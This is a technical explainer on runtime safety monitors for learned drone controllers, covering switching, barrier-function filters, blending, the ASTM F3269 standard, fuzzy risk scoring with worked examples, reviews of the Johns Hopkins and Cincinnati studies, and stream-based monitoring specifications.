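A switch gives full control to either the network or the backup, so the system needs a rule for when to give control back to the network. Suppose it does so as soon as one more step would be recoverable, and the network always commands a constant speed. In the example, the network would regain control at 71 metres, once the drone had slowed to 10 metres per second, and the monitor would take it away again a tenth of a second later. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until some release condition holds, such as the other drone having left, but this makes the interruption longer.

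A filter changes the command as little as it can. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, plan one for a test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed leader. At every step the filter solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖²

subject to ∇*h*ᵢ(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*ᵢ(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every constraint *i*.

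The network's command is *u*_des, and *u* is the command that reaches the aircraft. The aircraft's state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is the motion it would have without a command and *g* is the effect of the command. Each *h*ᵢ is a control barrier function. It is zero or more inside the region the filter protects, and at every point in that region at least one permitted command satisfies the constraint. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which *h*ᵢ changes. The function *α* rises with *h*ᵢ and is zero when *h*ᵢ is zero, so *h*ᵢ may fall quickly while it is large but may not fall at the region's boundary.

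For the braking drone, take *h* = *r* − 60 − *v*²/10 and *α*(*h*) = *h*. If *u* is the acceleration towards the other drone, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/5, and the constraint becomes

*u* ≤ 5(*h*/*v* − 1).

At 151 metres and 20 metres per second, the limit is 7.75, which is more than the drone can manage, so the filter lets every command through. At 110 metres, the limit is −2.5, so the filter brakes at half strength.

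Singletary and colleagues do without the optimisation and mix the two commands instead:

command = (1 − *λ*) × learned command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = e^(−*βH*).

*λ* is almost zero far from the boundary and 1 at the boundary. The method avoids calculating the gradient of *H*, which is laborious for an aircraft with many state variables. It has been flown on a modified F-16 with a human pilot in place of the network.

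The table compares the three methods when the network commands zero acceleration. In every row, the drone is still flying at 20 metres per second and *β* is 0.1 per metre.

| Distance | Switch | Filter | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 151 m | 0 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 120 m | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 110 m | 0 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| 100 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

*Acceleration sent to the autopilot, in metres per second squared.*

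Filtering and blending act earlier and more gently. The filter needs a sound model of the aircraft and a valid *h*, which is difficult to find when thrust and turning are limited. With several constraints, there may be no command that satisfies them all. With blending, if the network commands a right turn around another drone and the backup commands a left turn, an even mixture of the two sends the drone straight ahead. The guarantee still holds because the backup has full control at the boundary, but the drone has moved closer to the other one without starting to turn.

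NASA's ICAROUS, a software system for small drones, divides the work differently. Verified software first calculates safe ranges of manoeuvres, an unverified optimiser picks one from those ranges, and a verified check examines the choice (Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues, *ICAROUS*). If the optimiser finds no answer, a correct but less efficient manoeuvre is always available. The same approach would suit the NASA separation network with its 91 headings. The verified software could remove the unsafe headings, and the drone would take the highest-scoring one left.

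### A two-second encounter

The braking example ignored delays. They matter much more when both aircraft are moving. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 30.9 metres per second each, a closing speed of 61.8. The sensors first detect the other drone at 185 metres, and the collision distance is 60 metres. If neither drone turns, the time available is

(185 − 60)/61.8 ≈ 2.0 seconds.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the 2017 and 2021 editions of an industry standard, contains a useful way to divide up this time. The 2017 text separates the delay in processing sensor data, the delay in deciding, the delay before the backup begins to move the aircraft, and the time the manoeuvre itself takes. The values here are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a small drone:

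| Stage | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the detection is a real aircraft | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Running the monitor and the switch | 0.1 s | 1.4 s |
| Tilting the drone into the turn | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |

The drone has one second left to turn. With a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which takes a bank of about 27 degrees, it moves ½ × 5 × 1² = 2.5 metres sideways before the distance falls to 60 metres. About a second later, the drones pass each other roughly 10 metres apart. They would probably not touch, but they would break the 60-metre limit.

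The encounter was already unrecoverable when the sensors detected it, so a faster monitor would not have helped. Even with no delay, the drone would have to begin its turn about 307 metres away to stay 60 metres clear of an intruder that holds its course. The drones close another 62 metres during the one-second delay, so the first detection must come at about 370 metres, which is 5 seconds before the 60-metre limit instead of 2. If both drones turn, in opposite directions, detection at about 285 metres is enough. This reduces the required sensor range by about 85 metres, but the two backups must agree on the turns before the encounter.

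The calculation is sensitive to how sharply the drone can turn. Yarramreddy and colleagues list a maximum heading change rate of 150 degrees per second for the drone in NASA's simulations. A small multirotor can plausibly rotate that fast while hovering, but changing its direction of travel that fast at 20 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of 52 metres per second squared, more than five times gravity. A monitor that used this figure as the drone's turning rate in flight would classify many unrecoverable states as recoverable.

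### On board or at the service provider

A monitor at the service provider can use the tracks of many drones, including ones that a single drone's sensors can't detect. But it depends on a radio link, and a drone would lose the monitor's protection if that link failed. A one-second link delay makes little difference to NASA's learned service, which acts at least a minute ahead, but it would use up half the time available in the two-second encounter.

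A monitor can run on the ground if it reviews tactical plans or warns that several learned controllers are interfering with one another, but one that must prevent a collision within seconds has to be on board, together with its switch and its backup. Consiglio and colleagues divide the work similarly. Ground systems approve flights and set airspace limits, while software on the drone keeps to those limits and avoids other traffic.

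### What independence requires

A monitor that runs in the same program as the network can crash with it, so the two need at least separate software and protected memory, and preferably separate processors. The network must have no means of operating the switch. The monitor should also not share the network's assumptions. If engineers trained the network on intruders that fly straight, and the monitor also predicts straight paths, both will be wrong about an intruder that turns.

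The most serious weakness is that the monitor and the network share sensors. Suppose the drone flying towards its hovering neighbour has a satellite receiver that places it 50 metres too far back. When the true distance is 101 metres, the monitor receives 151 and does not intervene. It selects the backup only when the reported distance falls to 101 metres. The true distance is then 51 metres, already inside the limit, and the drone stops 11 metres from its neighbour. The monitor's rule and arithmetic were correct, and comparing its position with the network's would not have exposed the error, because both were wrong by the same 50 metres.

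Input checks catch some of these errors. A position that jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second implies a speed of 500 metres per second, which no small drone can reach. An error that grows by half a metre per second reaches 50 metres after 100 seconds, but it adds only 5 centimetres per cycle, which looks normal. To detect it, the drone needs a source that does not rely on the same satellites, such as a radar or a camera. If engineers can put a limit on the error, they can also enlarge the margin by that amount, but the monitor will then intervene earlier. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies a learned separation policy with a safety filter when satellite positioning is poor.

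A monitor on the ground still has the problem if the service provider relies on the positions that drones report. Jamming or false satellite signals over a neighbourhood could corrupt the reports of both drones in an encounter, which would also corrupt the provider's tracks.

A monitor is easier to make independent when it checks fixed boundaries. Consiglio and colleagues pair ICAROUS with a separate monitor called SAFEGUARD, which checks only whether the drone stays within its permitted airspace. SAFEGUARD uses highly assured data and limits that the operator sets before the flight. It warns ICAROUS when a boundary is near and ends the flight if the drone is about to cross it or stops responding. The positions of other aircraft cannot be loaded before take-off, so a separation monitor always depends on live data, often from a single source.

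Another approach is to add a different kind of monitor that can override the first. In the wingman test that Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues plan, the filter handles collisions and boundaries. The test aircraft's own limits can turn off both the network and the filter, and a human safety pilot can take control at any time. An error in the filter's model of collisions would not prevent either from overriding the filter.

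### When monitors disagree

A drone may carry separate monitors for other aircraft, the ground, obstacles and airspace boundaries. Suppose a helicopter approaches from the left, a no-fly zone begins on the right and a roof is close below. The traffic monitor selects a right turn, but the boundary monitor rules it out, and the ground monitor rules out a descent.

NASA ranks the monitors by the seriousness of the consequence each is meant to prevent. Skoog's slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, label an air collision "loss of life", a collision with the ground "loss of property" and a loss of separation "behavioral". When monitors conflict, the system follows the one with the most serious consequence. The drone therefore turns right into the no-fly zone, which the FAA-NASA traffic model also allows.

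Fixed labels suit a small drone that meets a helicopter, but they are too crude for two small drones that meet above a school playground. There, a collision would destroy property, but a hurried descent could kill someone. A better ranking would estimate the consequences of each manoeuvre at the drone's current location. It would need more data and software, which would also need assurance.

Singletary and colleagues avoid ranking the constraints by using only the smallest margin. A drone 40 metres from a boundary and 15 metres from a roof therefore has a margin of 15 metres. This works as long as one backup manoeuvre can satisfy every constraint. Their 180-degree turn at constant height, for example, keeps the drone within both a boundary and a height limit. With the helicopter, the zone and the roof, there may be no such manoeuvre. The combined margin is then negative and does not show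 which rule to break, so emergencies still need a ranking. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the industry standard, list how to choose between conflicting monitors and backups as a problem for further research.

### The ASTM standard

That standard is F3269-21, from the standards body ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) was written with drones in mind but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems. Its vocabulary corresponds closely to the parts described above:

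| Term used here | ASTM's term |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | Complex Function |
| Input checks | Input Manager |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor |
| Switch | RTA Switch |
| Backup controller | Recovery Function |
| Edge of the safe set (60 m in the braking example) | Predefined Bounds |
| Point of handover (102 m) | Safety Monitor Trigger Threshold |

The standard describes four possible outcomes. The aircraft may never cross the threshold. It may cross the threshold, recover under the backup and return to the learned controller. It may stay safely under the backup until the flight ends. Or it may leave the Predefined Bounds despite the backup, which counts as a failure of the whole system.

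Under the standard, only the monitor may control the switch, and the switch must always pass on exactly one source. Handovers must not jolt the aircraft. The backup must accept only data that have passed the input checks, and it must be ready when selected. The designer must quantify every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery. The sum of these delays is what made 185 metres too short. Where several monitors can disagree, an arbitrator must choose between them using defined priorities. The standard leaves these priorities to the designer and suggests choosing the backup with the lowest-risk outcome.

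The designer must also calculate the system's coverage and use the system only within it:

*D*_RTA = (*D*_RF1 ∪ *D*_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (*D*_M1 ∪ *D*_M2 ∪ …).

Each *D*_RF is the set of conditions in which one backup provably works, and each *D*_M is the set in which one monitor provably detects trouble. A condition is covered if it lies in at least one set of each kind. Taken literally, the formula would count a condition as covered even if the danger is another aircraft and the only working monitor checks airspace boundaries. Nagarajan and colleagues state a stricter intention, that the monitor must be able to detect the misbehaviour and trigger a suitable backup. On either reading, the head-on encounter at 185 metres is not covered, so an operator would need longer-range sensors or slower drones.

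According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the input checks, monitor, switch and backup must all meet the level of assurance that the learned controller's task demands. If a failure in that task could be catastrophic, all four must meet the strictest level. They are easier to assure than a network trained for dense traffic because they are smaller and simpler. Under the standard, designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor Complex Function.

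The definition of a complex function matters for monitors built from fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. The 2017 edition defined a complex function as one whose effects are difficult to predict, and it listed fuzzy logic among the causes, next to machine learning. The 2021 edition still names fuzzy logic as a feature of the parts that developers may want to use without full assurance, but it counts any function that has not been through accepted design assurance as complex. A fuzzy monitor can therefore qualify as a trusted part if its developers produce the same evidence as for any other monitor. Readable rules are not enough, because anyone can understand the rule "if the other drone is near and closing fast, the risk is high" without knowing whether twenty such rules, blended together, will trigger the backup at 101 metres or at 99.

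## How a fuzzy rule base scores risk

A fuzzy inference system is a set of if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. It takes measurements, such as the distance to another drone, and returns one number. In a safety monitor, this number is usually a risk score, and the monitor acts when the score crosses a fixed threshold. If the rule base is small, anyone can calculate by hand exactly which measurements make the monitor act.

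*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 paper, divides the calculation into four steps. Fuzzification turns each measurement into degrees of truth, inference applies the rules, aggregation combines their results, and defuzzification reduces the combined result to one value. The worked example that follows has two inputs and four rules, and its numbers don't come from any real monitor.

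### Degrees of "near"

An ordinary rule needs a sharp cutoff. If "near" means closer than 125 metres, a drone at 124 metres is near and one at 126 metres is not, although a satellite receiver can easily be wrong by more than those 2 metres. A membership function replaces the cutoff with a curve that gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a measured distance counts as "near". The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh introduced the idea in 1965.

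Let *d* be the distance to the closest other drone and *e* the drone's distance from its planned route, both in metres. In the example,

near = (200 − *d*)/150 for *d* between 50 and 200,

off course = (*e* − 10)/40 for *e* between 10 and 50.

"Near" is 1 when a drone is within 50 metres of its neighbour and falls linearly to 0 at 200 metres and beyond. "Off course" is 0 when the drone is within 10 metres of its route and rises linearly to 1 at 50 metres and beyond. "Far" is 1 minus "near", and "on course" is 1 minus "off course". A drone 120 metres from its neighbour and 30 metres off its route is therefore near to degree 0.53, far to degree 0.47, and both off course and on course to degree 0.5.

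The degree of 0.53 describes how well the measured distance of 120 metres fits what the designer means by "near". Like the other degrees, it is not a probability. Another designer could define "near" with a different curve that is equally reasonable.

The "off course" curve serves the same purpose as conformance monitoring, but without the sharp boundaries of the nested volumes in the FAA-NASA model. *Contribution to the implementation of Unmanned Traffic Management System (UTM) using distributed fuzzy control* proposes fuzzy logic for this kind of compliance monitoring.

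### Four rules, one score

The example has one rule for each combination of conditions, and each rule assigns a risk score. If the other drone is near, the risk is 1.0 when this drone is off course and 0.7 when it is on course. If the other drone is far, the risk is 0.4 when this drone is off course and 0.05 when it is on course.

All four rules apply at once, to different degrees. The weight *w* of a rule is the product of the degrees of its two conditions, and the score is the weighted average of the conclusions *z*:

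risk = (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + *w*₄*z*₄) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄).

In this example the weights always add up to 1, so the division doesn't change the result. The table shows the calculation for a drone that stays 30 metres off course while the distance to its neighbour shrinks from 120 metres to 100.

| Rule | Conclusion | Weight at 120 m | Adds to score | Weight at 100 m | Adds to score |
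|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, off course | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Near, on course | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Far, off course | 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Far, on course | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | | **0.56** | | **0.64** |

With an alarm line at 0.6, the monitor is silent at 120 metres and has raised the alarm by 100.

Multiplying out the four rules gives a single formula, in which *n* is the degree of "near" and *o* the degree of "off course":

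risk = 0.05 + 0.65*n* + 0.35*o* − 0.05*no*.

Setting this equal to 0.6 gives the exact alarm distance, which is 73 metres for a drone on its route, 110 metres for one 30 metres off course, and 150 metres for one 50 metres or more off course. The designer never wrote these distances down. They follow from the curves, the conclusions and the alarm line together, so someone who reads only the rules will not see them.

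A risk score of 0.56 does not mean a 56 per cent chance of collision. To estimate the actual chance, engineers would have to collect many encounters with that score, in flight or in a good simulator, and count how many ended in a collision.

### Which rules raised the alarm

At 100 metres, the "near and off course" rule supplies 52 per cent of the score and the "near and on course" rule supplies another 36 per cent. A monitor can print these shares next to the alarm, which is the main reason to call such a system explainable. Printing them doesn't show how much they help the person reading them.

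The shares only partly explain what caused the alarm. The score rose from 0.56 to 0.64 entirely because the other drone came closer, since the distance from the route did not change. But the alarm would not have sounded if the drone had not strayed. A drone on its route, 100 metres from the other drone, would have scored 0.48, and this one could stop the alarm by returning to within about 25 metres of its route. A rule about drones on course supplies a third of the alarm, even though this drone has strayed, because 30 metres from the route counts as half "on course".

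The slopes make the score change gradually, but the alarm still switches at a fixed threshold. Around 110 metres, a 5-metre error in the distance changes the score by only 0.02, but that is enough to turn the alarm on and off repeatedly as the measured distance fluctuates. One remedy is to cancel the alarm only when the score has dropped to 0.5, which for this drone happens at 134 metres.

### A score that comes too late

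A more serious defect in the example is that none of its rules includes speed. Two drones 100 metres apart get the same score whether they are flying towards each other or away from each other. The braking drone of the previous section flew at 20 metres per second towards a hovering neighbour, needed 40 metres to stop and had to stay 60 metres away. If it is on its planned route, the fuzzy alarm comes at 73 metres, so the drone stops only 33 metres from its neighbour.

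Adding a third input for closing speed would help but would require more rules. With two conditions for each input, three inputs make eight rules and four make sixteen. A neater fix is to measure "near" by the room left after braking, *r* − 60 − *v*²/10, where *r* is the distance and *v* is the closing speed. Suppose "near" is 1 when no room is left and falls to 0 at 100 metres of room. A drone on its route at 20 metres per second then triggers the alarm at about 115 metres and can stop 75 metres away.

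This version also guarantees that the alarm comes before the drone runs out of room, whatever its distance from the route. When no room is left, "near" is 1 and the rules give a score of at least 0.7, which is above the alarm line of 0.6. The guarantee depends on the braking formula and on the neighbour staying still. The fuzzy rules can only make the alarm earlier, for example when the drone has strayed from its route.

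### Words or numbers as conclusions

The four rules above are Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rules, each of which concludes with a number or a formula that gives one. In the older type, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani, each rule concludes with another fuzzy word, such as "high risk". *Heuristic design of fuzzy inference systems* (2019), a review of three decades of research, identifies this as the only difference between the two types, but this difference is enough to greatly shift the point at which an alarm goes off.

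To turn the example into a Mamdani system, let "low" risk fall from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at 0.5, let "medium" peak at 0.5, and let "high" rise from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at a score of 1. Near and off course gives high risk, far and on course gives low risk, and the two mixed cases give medium. The weight of a rule is usually the smaller of its two degrees instead of their product. The system cuts off the curve of each conclusion at the rule's weight, lays the cut curves over one another and follows their upper outline, *μ*(*y*). The score is the centre of gravity of the area under that outline:

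risk = ∫ *y* *μ*(*y*) d*y* / ∫ *μ*(*y*) d*y*.

For the drone 30 metres off course, the score is 0.51 when the other drone is 120 metres away and 0.53 at 100 metres. It never exceeds 0.56, even if the other drone is right beside it, so an alarm threshold of 0.6 would never be reached. This is partly because "off course" applies only to degree 0.5, which caps the weight of the high-risk rule however near the other drone comes. Using the centre of gravity also pulls every score towards the middle, so the score is only 0.83 even when "high" applies fully and nothing else does. A designer can lower the threshold or redraw the curves, but has to repeat that work for each type of system.

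A real drone experiment shows the same loss of precision. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry*, Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) built both types to estimate how far a drone should turn to face a ground robot. These systems estimate the steering command themselves rather than monitor another controller. Image-recognition software draws a box around the robot in the camera image, and the inputs are the box's horizontal position, area and height-to-width ratio. Each input is described with three words, which gives 27 rules, one for each combination.

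The Mamdani version was off by 4.04 degrees on average and about 9 degrees at worst, while the TSK version was off by 0.14 degrees on average and about 1.25 at worst. The Mamdani version chose to turn to the side on which the robot appeared in 91 per cent of pictures, and the TSK version did so in 90 per cent.

The comparison favours TSK partly because the team fitted all 108 coefficients in its rule formulas, four per rule, to the measured angles but fixed the Mamdani conclusions in advance. The drone also stood still in a laboratory, and the team split the pictures at random into training and test sets, so many test pictures probably closely resembled training pictures. The fitted rules are also harder to read, because a weighted sum of three measurements means nothing to a pilot, unlike "turn sharply left". For a monitor with few rules, constant conclusions like those in the worked example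 are a reasonable compromise, since a reader can follow them and the score can still reach both ends of its scale.

### The Johns Hopkins studies

Researchers led by Lanier Watkins at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) have applied fuzzy monitoring to drone traffic. They began with a simulation of the traffic system, presented in June 2021, in which autonomous algorithms direct the drones. Joshua Silbermann, who managed APL's work on the small-drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance family, said in an APL press release that such algorithms need checking because different companies design their systems separately, and problems may emerge only when the systems meet in the same airspace. Watkins added that real drones stop following their flight plans and that satellite receivers return wrong coordinates. The group therefore planned a way to validate the algorithms' decisions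 and compensate for faulty components during operation.

*Assuring Autonomous UAS Traffic Management Systems Using Explainable, Fuzzy Logic, Black Box Monitoring*, by Hamilton, Watkins and colleagues, followed in August 2021. "Black box" normally means that the monitor has access to an algorithm's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings, an approach that would suit a neural network. Readers need the full seven-page text to find this monitor's inputs, curves and rules, because the paper's catalogue record has no abstract and press accounts of the group's work omit them.

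The better-known study, *The Roles of Autonomy and Assurance in the Future of Uncrewed Aircraft* (Watkins, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023), published in the IEEE magazine *Computer*, extended the work to three dimensions. The simulator combined flight planning, scheduling and collision avoidance, according to *Clearing the Skies* (Magill, 2023), an article based partly on an interview with Watkins. The team ran hundreds of thousands of scenarios with random variations. It added errors to the sensor readings and introduced "rogue" drones that left their planned routes.

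Unmanned Airspace's *John Hopkins researchers use artificial intelligence to prevent drones colliding* reports that collision avoidance algorithms greatly reduced accidents and that adding strategic deconfliction nearly eliminated them. Magill reports that the two together also cancelled out the effects of the rogue drones. Earlier studies had found that autonomous systems delay missions.

The fuzzy part of the simulator calculated a risk level for each drone. Unmanned Airspace describes the inputs as factors "ranging from proximity to obstacles to adherence to the planned route", the same two kinds of measurement as in the worked example. Neither article gives the membership curves, the rules or the risk level that would trigger an alarm.

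The good results are evidence about the traffic algorithms rather than the fuzzy score. The press accounts don't give the figures needed to judge the score: how often it rose before a near collision, how many seconds ahead, and how often it gave a false alarm. They also don't mention a backup controller that takes over when the score is high, so on the public evidence the system assesses risk but doesn't provide full runtime assurance.

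It is also unclear what the score was meant to check. Watkins described the fuzzy system to Magill with the words "Given a certain input, only certain outputs are acceptable", and compared assurance to looking over an algorithm's shoulder. That would be a check on the algorithm's decisions, whereas a risk level based on obstacles and routes measures how dangerous the situation is. The risk is high when a rogue drone flies at a delivery drone, even if the avoidance algorithm does everything right, and low when the algorithm makes a foolish turn in empty sky. A monitor for a learned controller probably needs both checks, because that foolish turn may be the only early sign of a fault that matters later in traffic.

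### Were the algorithms learned?

None of the public accounts establishes that the Johns Hopkins monitor supervised a learned controller. The laboratory's release refers to "autonomous algorithms". Unmanned Airspace's *John Hopkins researchers complete study on autonomous drone traffic management* refers to AI algorithms, but also reports that the team "programmed algorithms to avoid collisions". This wording is inconclusive, because journalists use "AI" for a lot of software that involves no training, and people can also be said to program a neural network. But no account mentions training, a reward or a network, and a writer describing a learned controller would normally mention at least one of them.

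The studies are therefore best read as work on monitoring autonomous traffic software in general. The method could carry over to learned controllers, since a monitor that uses only positions and commands works the same way whatever produced the commands, but the results may not. Watkins and colleagues warn that some autonomy algorithms may have unknown failure states, and learned controllers have failures of their own, such as giving confident advice in encounters outside their training. Finding out whether a fuzzy score catches those failures in time would take an experiment with a learned controller in the loop.

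*SAGE-LLM* (2026) tests a fuzzy safety check on the decisions of a large language model that controls a drone, not a traffic management service. The check is a fuzzy version of the control barrier function. When the researchers removed it, safety fell significantly. A configuration that relied on the fuzzy check alone was safer but succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. This is some evidence that a fuzzy layer can make a learned drone controller safer.

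### Cincinnati's clearance rules

A more recent system from the University of Cincinnati has published rules that readers can inspect. In *Optimal Take-off under Fuzzy Clearances*, Henry, Tsai and Cohen (2026) put a fuzzy layer in front of an optimiser that plans an unmanned aircraft's climb after take-off. The fuzzy layer decides which detected objects the aircraft must avoid and by how much, so that the optimiser doesn't calculate a new path for every distant bird. The layer does not monitor the optimiser, which is conventional software rather than a learned controller. The study is a simulation and assumes a perfect radar.

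The layer consists of three small TSK systems, each with two inputs and one output.

The **radius stage** uses the type of object (air vehicle or bird) and its size (small, medium or large) to set the clearance around it.

The urgency stage uses the object's distance (small, medium or large) and its closing rate, which has four categories, from moving away to closing fast.

The **activation stage** uses the radius and the urgency to decide whether the object becomes a constraint on the path.

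Splitting the scoring into three stages keeps the rule base short. The four measured inputs have two, three, three and four words, so a single system would need 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 rules to cover every combination. The three stages have 25 rules as printed. Engineers call such a network of small systems a genetic fuzzy tree when an evolutionary search has tuned its parameters. Henry and colleagues have not tuned theirs yet but plan to.

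Several numbers come from regulations. Every air vehicle, whatever its size, gets a radius of 5,556 metres, or three nautical miles, which is the horizontal separation in European air traffic rules. For birds, the team started from an FAA circular on airport bird radar. Such a radar can track 1,000 targets and distinguish those more than 50 metres apart. Packing 1,000 balls of 25 metres' radius as tightly as possible gives a flock with a radius of about 277 metres, which the team uses as its upper limit. The clearance for a large flock is 2.5 × *S* + 300 metres, where *S* is its size.

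An inspector can trace these numbers to their sources, which is an advantage over a neural network. But a number from an official source can still be unsuitable for drones. The distance of three nautical miles, for example, is meant for aircraft under air traffic control. Wing and Flytrex operate much closer together than that near Dallas, so they could hardly fly at the same time under this rule.

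The clearance also depends on the unit of *S*. The rule for flocks gives no unit, and the paper describes the inputs as normalised, or rescaled. The largest flock gets a clearance of about 990 metres if *S* is in metres, but about 300 metres, barely more than the flock's radius, if *S* is on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Urgency that grows with distance

Some of the printed urgency rules run the wrong way. For an object at medium distance that is closing fast, the urgency is

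*U* = 0.5 × *D* + 4,

where *D* is the distance. The other three rules for medium distance contain the same term, 0.5 × *D*, with a smaller constant or none. Suppose *D* runs from 0 to 1 and both 0.4 and 0.6 count fully as medium. The urgency is then 4.2 for the closer object and 4.3 for the one farther away.

The error is small on that scale, and blending with the neighbouring rules may hide it. At large distance the urgency of a fast-closing object drops to 2, so the blended score falls again as "medium" gives way to "large". But where only the medium rule applies, an object is scored as less urgent as it comes closer. The intended sign was probably a minus, though Henry and colleagues don't discuss this. A reader can find the error in a minute without software, which is a fair argument for readable rules. But the rules were published with the error in them, which is a warning that mistakes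 in readable rules can still be missed.

### Activation that dips

The team reported a fault in the activation stage. When it plotted the output for all combinations of inputs, the surface was non-monotonic, meaning it did not move steadily in one direction. Mandal and Jayaram call monotonicity an essential property and consider inference without it unreliable. In this system, the aircraft could stop avoiding an object just as avoiding it becomes more urgent.

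The printed activation rules give no hint of this:

| | Low urgency | Medium urgency | High urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small radius | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium radius | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Large radius | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rules are in order, since moving right or down in the table never lowers the conclusion. Tay gives two conditions that together guarantee a monotone output when the rules have constant conclusions, as these do. The rules must be in order, and the membership functions must divide up each input suitably. The table meets the first condition, so the fault most likely lies in the membership functions.

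An illustrative calculation for a medium radius shows how the membership curves can lower the activation as urgency rises. Suppose that at one level of urgency "low" holds to degree 0.2, "medium" to 0.8 and "high" to 0. The activation, a weighted average, is 0.8. At a higher level of urgency, all three hold to degree 0.1, and the activation falls to (0.1 + 0.1)/0.3 = 0.67. If the system treats an object as a constraint only above 0.7, it stops doing so when the object becomes more urgent. The cause is a gap between the curves for "medium" and "high", which cannot be seen in the list of rules.

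The four-rule example does not have this problem. Its score rises whenever *n* or *o* rises, because its slopes in *n* and *o*, 0.65 − 0.05*o* and 0.35 − 0.05*n*, are always positive. For larger systems, designers can build the curves to meet Tay's conditions, which guarantee that the output is monotone. Teh, Tay and Lim point out that a system can be monotone without meeting these conditions, and they propose a test that checks the output directly. Testing points on a grid can miss a narrow dip, but for some rule bases a proof can cover every point.

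Henry and colleagues expect an evolutionary search to remove the dip, but it will do so only if it penalises dips or rules out curves that cause them. A search that rewards only short flight times could easily make the surface worse.

### A penalty stuck at zero

The other reported fault was outside the fuzzy layer and undid its work. The optimiser looks for the path with the lowest cost, where

cost = (a constant × arrival time) + penalty for entering a clearance zone.

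The team chose a penalty instead of an absolute ban because objects move, and an updated clearance zone may suddenly reach the aircraft's current position. A ban would then leave the problem with no solution, but with a large penalty the optimiser can still find the least bad way out.

The penalty was exactly zero in every run, so the clearance zones had no effect. The planned path stayed the same even when the team moved the obstacles, and the aircraft flew the route it would have flown with no obstacles, regardless of the fuzzy layer's output.

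Henry and colleagues blame an incompatibility between recent versions of their two software packages, the FALCON toolbox and the solver IPOPT. They may be right, but they had not yet tested older versions, and a mistake in how they connected the penalty to the solver would produce the same symptom. Either way, the paper shows that the fuzzy layer produces decisions but offers no evidence that those decisions keep an aircraft clear of obstacles.

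The fault also affects the reported speed. Each path took two to three seconds to calculate, which the team considers promising for near real-time use. But the optimiser had nothing to avoid, and planning around moving obstacles is harder, so a working version may be slower. Even three seconds would be too long for the head-on encounter in the previous section, where the drones had two seconds.

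## Monitors written as formal specifications or learned as rules

The fuzzy rules in the previous section use only the latest measurements, but many traffic rules also concern time. For example, a gust may briefly push a drone out of its approved volume, but the drone must not stay outside. Engineers can write such a rule in a stream specification, a list of equations that a computer recalculates as data arrive. A program can also learn rules from records of when a system worked and when it failed, and a person can read both kinds of rule.

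### Equations over streams

Lola is a stream specification language that researchers first used to monitor digital circuits. RTLola extends it to data that arrive at irregular times. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains the language with the example of a drone that watches for nearby aircraft. An input stream is a series of measurements, such as position reports. An output stream is a series of values calculated with an equation from the inputs, other outputs or earlier values. A trigger is a condition that raises an alarm when it becomes true.

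This specification, in plain pseudocode, raises an alarm when a drone has been outside its approved volume for more than two seconds:

```
input  time
input  position

output inside      = position is within the approved volume
output last_inside = time, if inside is true
                     otherwise, the previous value of last_inside
                     (or time, if this is the first report)
output outside_for = time - last_inside

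trigger outside_for > 2   "Outside approved volume for over 2 seconds"
```

Suppose the drone reports its position once a second:

| Time (s) | Inside? | last_inside | outside_for | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | no | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 | yes | 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 | no | 2 | 1 | no |
| 4 | no | 2 | 2 | no |
| 5 | no | 2 | 3 | **yes** |
| 6 | yes | 6 | 0 | no |

The first excursion ends before the limit, and the count returns to zero. The second begins between 2 and 3 seconds, so when the alarm comes at 5 seconds, the drone has been outside for between two and three seconds. With ten reports a second, the alarm would come within a tenth of a second of the limit.

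*Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar rule, which requires a drone that leaves its permitted area to return within two seconds. The trigger checks only two moments, raising an alarm if the drone is outside now and was outside two seconds ago. On the flight in the table, it would give a false alarm at 3 seconds, because the drone was outside at 1 and 3 seconds but had returned in between. The formula fits on one line and is easy to read, but it doesn't quite match the rule as written in English.

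They also wrote a forward-looking version of the rule, which requires a drone that is outside now to be inside two seconds from now. The monitor still has to wait two seconds to check this, but it labels the alarm with the time of the earlier report. This is more useful to an investigator than to a backup controller. The forward version took up to 13.5 per cent longer to run and used almost the same memory.

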